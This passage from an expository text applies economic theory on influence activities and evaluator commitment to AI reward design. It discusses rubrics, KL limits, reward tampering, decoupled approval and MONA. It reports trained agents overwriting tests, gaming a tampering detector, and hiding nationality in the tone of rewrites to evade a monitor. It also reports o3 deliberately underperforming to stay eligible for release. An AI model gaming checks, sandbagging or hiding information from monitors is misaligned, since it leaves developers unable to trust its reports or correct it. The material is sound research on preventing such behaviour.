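Trying to influence an evaluator is worthwhile only if the evaluator can respond, so one remedy is to limit the evaluator's discretion, the freedom to decide how to use evidence after seeing it. Milgrom would limit discretion most over decisions that matter a great deal to employees but little to the organisation. Employees lobby hard over such decisions, and the organisation loses little if a crude rule sometimes gets them wrong.

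Flight attendants care a great deal about who works the flight to Rome, while the airline needs only someone qualified. The first contract that United's stewardesses won, in 1946, let them bid for flights in order of seniority (The American Prospect, 2023). According to the union leader Sara Nelson, one purpose was to stop managers from exploiting their power over schedules. The rule also left attendants with no reason to seek a manager's favour to get a better flight.

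### How much weight to promise

Suppose the manager of the employee who embellishes her record can commit in advance to giving it a weight $w$, after subtracting the embellishment the manager expects. Quality and luck each have a variance of 1, so the average squared error in the manager's estimate is $(1-w)^2+w^2$. The first part comes from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second from treating luck as quality. The employee embellishes by $bw$, which costs her $b^2w^2/2$. If a squared error of 1 costs the firm $10,000, the total loss in units of $10,000 is

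$$L(w)=(1-w)^2+w^2+\tfrac12 b^2w^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad w^*=\frac{2}{4+b^2}.$$

A manager with full discretion will use a weight of 0.5, because that gives the most accurate estimate.

| Stake b | Loss with full discretion (w = 0.5) | Loss if the manager ignores the record | Best weight to commit to | Loss at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
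| 3 | 1.625 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.85 |

At a stake of 1, commitment saves only $250. Once the stake exceeds 2, the firm and the employee together would be better off if the manager never saw the record than if the manager used it freely. But giving the record a small weight is always better than giving it none, because a small weight improves the estimate noticeably while causing almost no embellishment.

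We can derive Milgrom's result by supposing that a squared error of 1 costs the firm $K$ instead of 1. The best weight is then $2/(4+b^2/K)$, which falls as the employee's stake rises and the firm's stake shrinks. Ignoring the record beats full discretion when $b^2>4K$. In the earlier example of choosing how senior a job to give the employee, $b$ was 1 and $K$ was 0.2, so ignoring the record cost $2,000 and full discretion cost $2,250. Committing to a weight of 0.22 would have cost $1,556.

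The manager will later want to break this commitment, as with a promise to ignore influence. At a stake of 3, an employee who trusts the commitment embellishes by 0.46. By the time the record arrives, she has already made that effort, and the manager could cut the error from 0.74 to 0.50 by returning to a weight of 0.5. If she expects the manager to do this, she embellishes by 1.5 and the loss is 1.625. The firm therefore needs a contract or procedure that the manager cannot easily set aside.

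A low weight is also wrong if the employee's effort is useful. If each unit of effort is worth $v$ to the firm, the best weight is $(2+vb)/(4+b^2)$. When $b$ and $v$ are both 1, the best weight is 0.6, so the firm should commit to giving the record more weight than its value as evidence justifies.

### Seniority and fixed pay

A seniority rule ignores the record and uses years of service, which an employee can increase only by staying. In *Years of Service and Probability of Promotion*, Abraham and Medoff surveyed a large random sample of private American firms and found that seniority counted towards promotion independently of productivity, even in decisions that involved no union. Unions made an important difference, but a smaller one than commonly supposed. This fits Milgrom's theory, since firms apparently choose such rules without a union forcing them to. But a firm might also reward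 long service to keep trained staff or because its employees think it fair.

Fixed pay scales reduce the stake instead of the weight. If two posts pay the same, employees have less reason to lobby for either. In the example above, cutting the stake from 3 to 1.5 reduces the loss under full discretion from 1.625 to 0.78, and the manager can still use the record.

Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, suggest that Japanese firms used both methods. These firms promoted people largely by seniority, paid employees of the same age similar wages, kept senior executives' pay relatively low and gave key decision makers lifetime employment. This let them involve many employees in decisions without encouraging too much lobbying. But when pay is flat, valued employees may leave for more money, and those who stay have less reason to do useful work as well as to lobby.

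People can also take advantage of a rigid rule. View from the Wing's *Flight Attendant ‘Cartel’ Busted* describes senior attendants at American Airlines who offered their trips to junior colleagues for an average of $200. The buyers presumably valued the trips more than the sellers did, so this was not the wasted effort that concerned Milgrom. But it let senior attendants profit from trips they didn't want to work. American wanted sole discretion to decide who was selling trips, and the union agreed to help only if it had a say in the standards.

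### Closing the door

Powell considers a closed-door policy, under which the two managers in his model agree not to receive the signal. They might cut the staff who gather information, or fill their schedules to leave no time for meetings. Neither manager then has a signal to distort, but whoever is in control has to decide using only prior knowledge.

Suppose one manager controls both marketing decisions and both managers care equally about them ($k=1$). The closed door is then better than an open one if

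$$\varphi h>\frac{1}{\Delta^2}.$$

The policy therefore suits managers who disagree strongly (a high Δ), already know a lot (a high $h$) and would give the signal a high weight if they saw it. The next table shows the costs when Δ is 2, $h$ is 1 and φ is 0.5, and adds two compromises. In the first, which Powell allows for, the managers add noise to the signal, so it deserves less weight. In the second, they keep the signal clear but make a binding promise to give it less weight than it deserves.

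| Policy | Cost of misjudging consumers | Influence cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Closed door | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Signal blurred until it deserves a weight of 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 1.88 |
| Clear signal, with a binding promise to give it a weight of 1/6 | 1.44 | 0.22 | 1.67 |

The promise gives the lowest total, but the manager in control would want to break it. If the signal is blurred, the managers don't have to promise what weight it will get, because 1/8 is the weight that gives the best estimate from the blurred signal. The total is 0.21 higher with blurring than with the promise.

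Powell acknowledges that managers would always like to start listening at the last minute, when it is too late for anyone to distort the signal. To prevent this, he suggests they could work far away from the people who want their attention, give the decision to someone who sticks to the rules, or decide before the information arrives.

In Powell's model, closed doors work best with unified control. Dividing control reduces influence costs, but a closed door already eliminates them, so the managers should give both decisions to whichever of them cares more. Powell offers this as a reason why dealings inside firms follow more rigid rules than dealings between firms.

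Powell also uses the model to reinterpret a 2007 study by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, who scored manufacturing plants on 18 management practices and found that firms with low scores performed worse. Powell argues that firms with more internal disagreement perform worse anyway, and that they adopt rigid practices to contain the influence activities this disagreement causes. Forcing them to modernise would then make them less efficient. The argument assumes that firms choose their practices well, and Powell concedes that some may be unaware of better ones.

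### Underusing data to improve it

In the employee's case, a lower weight saves effort but worsens the manager's estimate. When people differ in how well they game a signal, a slightly lower weight can improve the estimate. The search engine in the earlier example kept refitting its ranking to new data until the weight on a site's text settled at 0.68, which left 32% of the engine's original uncertainty. Frankel and Kartik prove that the engine should commit to a lower weight, which is 0.59 in this example. Websites then game the ranking less, and the remaining uncertainty falls to 29%.

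This works because 0.68 is the weight that best fits the data. Lowering the weight slightly from there hardly affects accuracy by itself, but it immediately reduces gaming, which makes the text more informative. Here too, the engine has an incentive to break its commitment. Once websites have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the best weight on the new data is 0.74, which would reduce the uncertainty to 26%. Websites would then respond to the higher weight, and further refitting would return the weight to 0.68.

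These figures count only accuracy. By that standard, even a weight of 0.68 is better than ignoring the text. The employee's manager, by contrast, did worse at high stakes than if the manager had ignored her record, because the loss included her wasted effort. Frankel and Kartik note that a government that cares about the effort citizens put into qualifying for a benefit should reduce the weight further. An evaluator who gains from the effort should raise it. If gaming ability itself makes up more than 38% of what the evaluator wants to measure, the advice to underuse the data reverses, and the evaluator should commit to a higher weight than refitting would reach. The refitted weight would also no longer be 0.68.

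Commitment is most practical for an evaluator with market power. If only one of many colleges gave test scores less weight, it would choose students less accurately than its rivals, and applicants would still prepare for the test because the other colleges used it. Frankel and Kartik suggest that better admissions would then require collusion or government intervention. When evaluators have several kinds of evidence, they should reduce the weight most on whatever is easiest to manipulate. For example, if people can change how much credit they are using more easily than how long they have had credit, a credit score should rely relatively less on current use and more on the length of their credit history.

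### Fixed rules for AI systems

Developers can make a commitment that a manager would find hard to keep, because a reward program applies the same weights until the developers change them. But the economists' remedy also requires the evaluation to respond weakly to anything the agent can manipulate, and many fixed rewards for AI systems respond strongly to things the agent can manipulate.

One example is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. It prevents a grader from giving extra points for charm. But if the rubric gives a point for citing a source, a system can earn that point by citing an irrelevant source. A grader with discretion could notice this and withhold the point. Years of service are a safer basis for a fixed rule because employees cannot easily fake them.

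Automatic checks on a mathematical answer or a program resemble a seniority rule in that there is no grader to flatter. However, the whole reward then depends on passing the check, and the models that Wu and Tang trained responded by overwriting their tests. A check of the final answer also gives no credit for a clear explanation, so it suits tasks where the right answer is most of what the principal wants.

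The closest counterpart to a low $w$ is a limit on how far training may follow the reward model. In the earlier formula, a trained system gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_{\text{old}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Multiplying the reward $r$ by $w$ is equivalent to dividing β by $w$, so a higher β, like a lower $w$, weakens the response to everything the reward model measures.

Suppose a system gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time, and an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model 0.1% of the time. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

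| Strength of the reward (1/β) | Average score | Average true value | Average true value if developers cap scores at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 2.39 | −0.55 | 0.68 |

Without a cap, the best of these strengths is 1. Stronger pressure raises the score but lowers the true value, because the exploit comes to dominate. A weak reward prevents this but also leaves most answers ordinary, just as a low weight on the employee's record discards some of the information it contains about her. The cap is more selective because it stops the exploit from scoring higher than a good answer, so training cannot make the exploit more common relative to good answers. But developers have to know where to set the cap, and good and excellent answers get the same score once scores are capped.

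In their work on reward shaping, Wang and colleagues treat the designer as moving first and combine a cap with an exaggerated reward. The best reward in their model gives the maximum to every answer that the user values above a threshold and nothing to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value that the resulting system delivers. In the earlier example, the user valued slanted answers at 1 and neutral answers at 2. Giving slanted answers a reward of 0 and neutral answers a reward of 3 makes the average value and the threshold both 1.69.

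Wang and colleagues' designer, like Frankel and Kartik's search engine, commits to a rule that anticipates the response. The search engine should respond less to its data because its rankings provoke gaming, whereas Wang and colleagues exaggerate the reward to overcome the system's inertia. Their method also assumes that the user's values are known. An answer that fools the model of those values can also earn the maximum reward.

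They used a smoother version of this reward to steer two language models as they wrote, without retraining them. It produced the highest average reward in every setting, and in one test it raised the average from 3.10 to 3.37, while a simple cap lowered it to 2.96. To check for reward hacking, they had GPT-4 compare answers, and their method won or tied in about 67% to 70% of comparisons with each of three alternatives. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two equally good methods would each score 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

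### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers who find that a reward model favours long answers often reduce only the reward for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace one bias with another. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word).

| After training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
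|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The model's confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident. This resembles the multitask problem, in which an agent's effort depends on all its incentives together. The rise in confidence was small, however, and accuracy may have fallen partly because shorter answers left the model less room to work through the problem.

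Flattery could be another substitute, though it did not increase significantly in the training experiment. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a penalty on length might favour them.

Developers usually test such a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on such a set can show that the correction worked, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in it. The same test results are compatible with a real improvement, a new bias or a loss of quality, depending on which system the developers then train.

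On this kind of test, one published correction for length cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the four strongest models scored shorter ones higher after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Twelve showed that the trained system had improved, but did not report whether other biases had grown. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on at least two different starting models and measuring quality, length, confidence and flattery in the answers those models produce under the new reward. Such a test can still miss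 a bias that nobody thought to measure.

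## Separating the agent from its evaluation

A fixed rule limits what an evaluator can do with the evidence. An organisation can instead leave the evaluator free to judge, and make it harder for anyone to influence that judgement. It can hide who the evaluator is, or stop people from choosing and paying their own evaluator. Developers of AI systems can also design training so that an agent gains nothing by tampering.

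### Civil servants who did not know their evaluator

China hires college graduates as junior civil servants in rural townships on two-year contracts. Each reports to two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, but only one writes the evaluation that counts towards a permanent post. Some graduates try to please that supervisor by making his tea or picking up his children from school.

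In 2017, de Janvry and colleagues worked with two provincial governments to test what happens when these graduates don't know which supervisor will evaluate them. The experiment covered all 3,785 of them in the two provinces. The researchers chose each graduate's evaluator at random. At the start of the year, they told two-thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was, and told the rest that a name would be drawn at the end of the year.

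When graduates knew which of their two supervisors was the evaluator, he gave them better ratings than the other supervisor did. Making one supervisor the evaluator instead of the other shifted the gap between their ratings by 0.31 points in his favour on a scale from 1 to 7, so the evaluator's rating was about 0.16 points higher on average. The two supervisors' ratings did not differ significantly when graduates did not know who the evaluator was.

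The researchers had not told the supervisors who the evaluator was. Where the graduates knew, about two-thirds of the supervisors did not find out until after they had given their ratings. The gap was almost the same among these supervisors, so it probably came from the graduates' behaviour. Graduates were also 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from a given supervisor if he was the evaluator, and they improved more in the areas he valued. Evaluators favoured graduates from their own home county by 0.19 points, but only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them. This suggests that sharing a home county made it easier for graduates to win the evaluator over, rather than making him more generous by itself.

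The next table shows how hiding the evaluator's identity changed the graduates' performance.

| Measure | Change when graduates did not know the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
| Monthly pay of nurses | +116 yuan (6.2%) |

The colleagues' ratings are good evidence of better work, because colleagues had no say in promotions and graduates had little reason to court them. The pay figures also point to better work, since bonuses depended on things like attendance and overtime. The improvement in ratings was about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The nurses' pay gain was equivalent to almost six extra night shifts a month, but that estimate comes from only 193 nurses and is imprecise.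 About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but hiding the evaluator did not affect how many dropped out.

The evidence of flattery is weaker. When the evaluator was known, roughly 15% of graduates called their relationship with a supervisor the hardest part of the job. Hiding the evaluator reduced that share by 3 percentage points. The researchers could not observe favours directly, and they treat this result as only suggestive.

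### Auditors whom the plants could not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had more control over their evaluators. The state required yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. A plant could therefore look for an auditor who would write a favourable report, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network whose members studied the system.

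*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants. The researchers put 233 plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

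Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants also polluted less, which is the most important result because it shows that plants changed their behavior when they could no longer buy a good report. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

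The overall comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, but the changes probably reinforced one another. Suppose a false report brings an auditor $100 in future business, and repeat measurements expose one false report in five. Under the old system, only a penalty above $500 would deter him. If his fee and amount of work don't depend on what he reports, even a small penalty is enough.

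A coding agent that chooses which tests to run, or which model reviews its work, is like a plant that hires its own auditor. Developers can take that choice away and recheck a random sample of the reviews. But the agent would still benefit from a good review, and the designs below try to remove this incentive.

### Judging plans by today's reward function

An ordinary agent has a reason to change its reward function because it values a future state by the function that will be in force when it gets there. Under current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent instead judges every future state by the function it has now:

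$$\text{ordinary agent: }\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_t)\qquad\text{current-function agent: }\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_{\text{now}}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and θ represents the settings of the reward function. A plan to rewrite θ and then collect a huge reward no longer looks attractive to the agent, because the current reward function does not give a huge reward for the result.

The agent may still have an incentive to protect its current reward function. In the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks, the program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. One version of the agent predicts that a correction would change its later behaviour, while another plans as if it will always follow the current function. The table shows the reward per step that each version expects, according to the current function.

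| Plan | Agent that foresees its change of behaviour | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the direct route, past the user | −1 (it will gather the diamond) | 2 (it expects to gather both rocks) |
| Go around the user | 2 (it will gather both rocks) | 2, but later |
| Go around the user and make diamonds count as well | 1 (it will gather everything) | 2, but later still |

The agent with foresight avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The other agent has no reason to make a detour, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

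The agent that ignores its change of behaviour is indifferent to correction, so it doesn't seek correction out. If the user were not in its path, it would go straight to the rocks. It can also waste effort piling up rocks that it has to remove after a correction.

The agent's indifference depends on two assumptions. The first is that today's reward depends only on the state of the world, not on the settings of future reward functions. The second is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

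This design does not stop an agent from covering a camera with pictures of diamonds, because doing so does not change the reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs instead of the camera image. An agent that taped up the pictures itself can still work out where the real diamond is. But the reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could exploit errors in the interpretation.

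### Learning a reward that the agent cannot steer

An agent can also treat the right reward function as something it has yet to learn, but it may then influence what it learns. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it should expect to learn on average.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants diamonds and a 30% chance that she wants rocks. Each object she wants is worth 1, and each object she doesn't want is worth −1. The agent can gather one diamond or two rocks. It can first ask her which she wants, or pressure her into saying "rocks".

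| What the agent does | Expected reward if it takes her answer at face value | Expected reward if learning is uninfluenceable |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers the diamond without asking | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asks, then gathers what she wants | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Makes her say "rocks", then gathers what seems best | 2.0 | 0.4 |

An honest answer settles the question, but the agent should still expect a 30% chance of rocks before it asks. Holmstrom's fair evaluator is similar, since no project can be expected to raise its opinion of a manager. A forced answer contains no information, so the uninfluenceable learner stays at 30% and gains nothing by forcing it.

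Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build such a learner. In direct learning, the agent treats everything the user says or does as evidence about what she wants. The designers have to specify how reliable that evidence is, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a sincere correction. In the counterfactual method, the agent works out what reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It may then ignore a real correction that she would not have made under that policy.

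Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a reason to seek information, perhaps by interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues derive these properties from causal diagrams and leave it to later work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval is easier to add to ordinary training. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. The supervisor considers the long-term consequences of the action being rated, and training reinforces that action according to the rating.

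Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates at 1, or tamper, which she rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and tampers half the time. On average, tampering adds 5 to the rating of either action, so work scores 6 and tampering scores 5. Work scores 1 more than tampering however often the agent tampers.

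This guarantee requires that tampering add the same amount to the rating of every action. Suppose it instead adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering scores 5 on average and work scores 1. Work would score higher only if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, and suggest that the method may still work if such tampering is rare enough.

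"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" tests decoupled approval in a simulated world built by Kumar and colleagues, where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, which the agent can change by pushing the blocks. The approval agents in the table differ only in whether they request feedback on the action they take or on one chosen independently.

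| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty when a detector finds tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

These approval figures are for the better of two learning algorithms. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent with incorruptible rewards had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so a rate of 6% is probably accidental.

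Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval. An approval agent maximises only its next rating, so it has no incentive to seek out blocks, but it still tampers when it comes across them. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering. Performance was about 7% lower than with incorruptible rewards.

The detector had caught an ordinary agent in 98% of episodes, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval does not need to detect tampering. However, the supervisor in these tests was a program that had learned from incorruptible rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. The results therefore do not show that people could supply enough accurate ratings, especially of actions they never see carried out.

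### Limiting the agent to one step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets plans in which earlier steps make later cheating possible. Ordinary training credits an action for all the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later.

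One test of MONA uses a gridworld where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and incurs a 0.01 step penalty. Ordinary training still rewards it because it leads to an extra point later, whereas MONA rewards it only if the overseer thinks it is a good move.

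In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

In the last test, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality,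 and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. An overseer who relies on a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden clue and bet on a high score.

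MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. A model can still flatter a user, write the expected answers into a program or persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

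Performance can fall much further with an imperfect overseer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repeated the camera test with a trained model as the overseer. The best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. An agent that does very little will seldom cheat, so a low cheating rate shows that a method works only if the agent also does the intended task.

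### Hidden evaluators and varied graders

The AI designs change what the agent gains from its actions, which an employer can rarely do. A graduate working in a Chinese township wants a permanent post under any evaluation scheme, and nobody can train her to care only about the present. MONA's agent is more like Holmstrom's manager in his last year. It would have no reason to prepare for later steps if the overseer did not reward preparation.

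Developers can also copy the Chinese experiment by drawing each grader at random from a varied group. Suppose a good answer scores 1 with every grader, while a trick scores 3 with graders that have a certain flaw and 0 with the rest. If one grader in four has the flaw, the trick earns 0.75 on average, so training favours the good answer. If two in four have it, the trick earns 1.5 and training favours the trick. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons may all share a flaw, such as favouring long or confident answers, and adding more of them would not help.

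The same limit applies to people. The employee in the earlier examples spends $1,250 on embellishing her record for one manager. If either of two managers might judge her and she has to win over each separately, she spends $625 in total. But if both read the same doctored record, she still spends $1,250, even if she doesn't know which one will judge her. The Chinese scheme worked because much of the flattery and special attention appealed to only one supervisor, while good work appealed to both.

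Varying the graders also fails if the agent can identify which one it faces, just as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study could identify which users were open to manipulation. Developers therefore have to remove clues to the grader's identity as well.

De Janvry and colleagues point out that if an organisation knows one supervisor is clearly the better judge, it may do better to appoint that supervisor openly than to hide who the evaluator is.

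### Lower stakes

Lowering the stakes, for instance with fixed pay scales, discourages good work as well as influence. A simplified version of de Janvry and colleagues' model shows how this differs from hiding the evaluator's identity. In this version, an hour of good work raises a supervisor's rating by the same amount as an hour of influence.

| Scheme | Return on an hour of work that both supervisors value | Return on an hour spent pleasing one supervisor |
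|---|---|---|
| Evaluator known | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator hidden | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evaluator known, prize halved | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hiding the evaluator makes good work more attractive relative to embellishment, while halving the prize only makes both less attractive. Lowering the stakes is still worthwhile if they were too high. If the employee can both work and embellish and φ is 0.5, cutting her stake from 2 to 1 raises the joint surplus from zero to its maximum of $2,500. Cutting it again to 0.5 lowers the surplus to about $1,900, because the lost work is now worth more than the savings.

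In AI training, halving every reward may do nothing, since some algorithms rescale each group of scores to the same spread. When it has an effect, it weakens the pressure towards good answers as well as exploits. Lower stakes would matter more to a system that considers later consequences, like the version of o3 that sometimes did badly on a test to stay eligible for release. If developers promised not to base the release decision on that test, the system would have less reason to hide its ability. But they could no longer use the test for the decision it was meant to inform, and a worrying result would give them a strong reason to break the promise.
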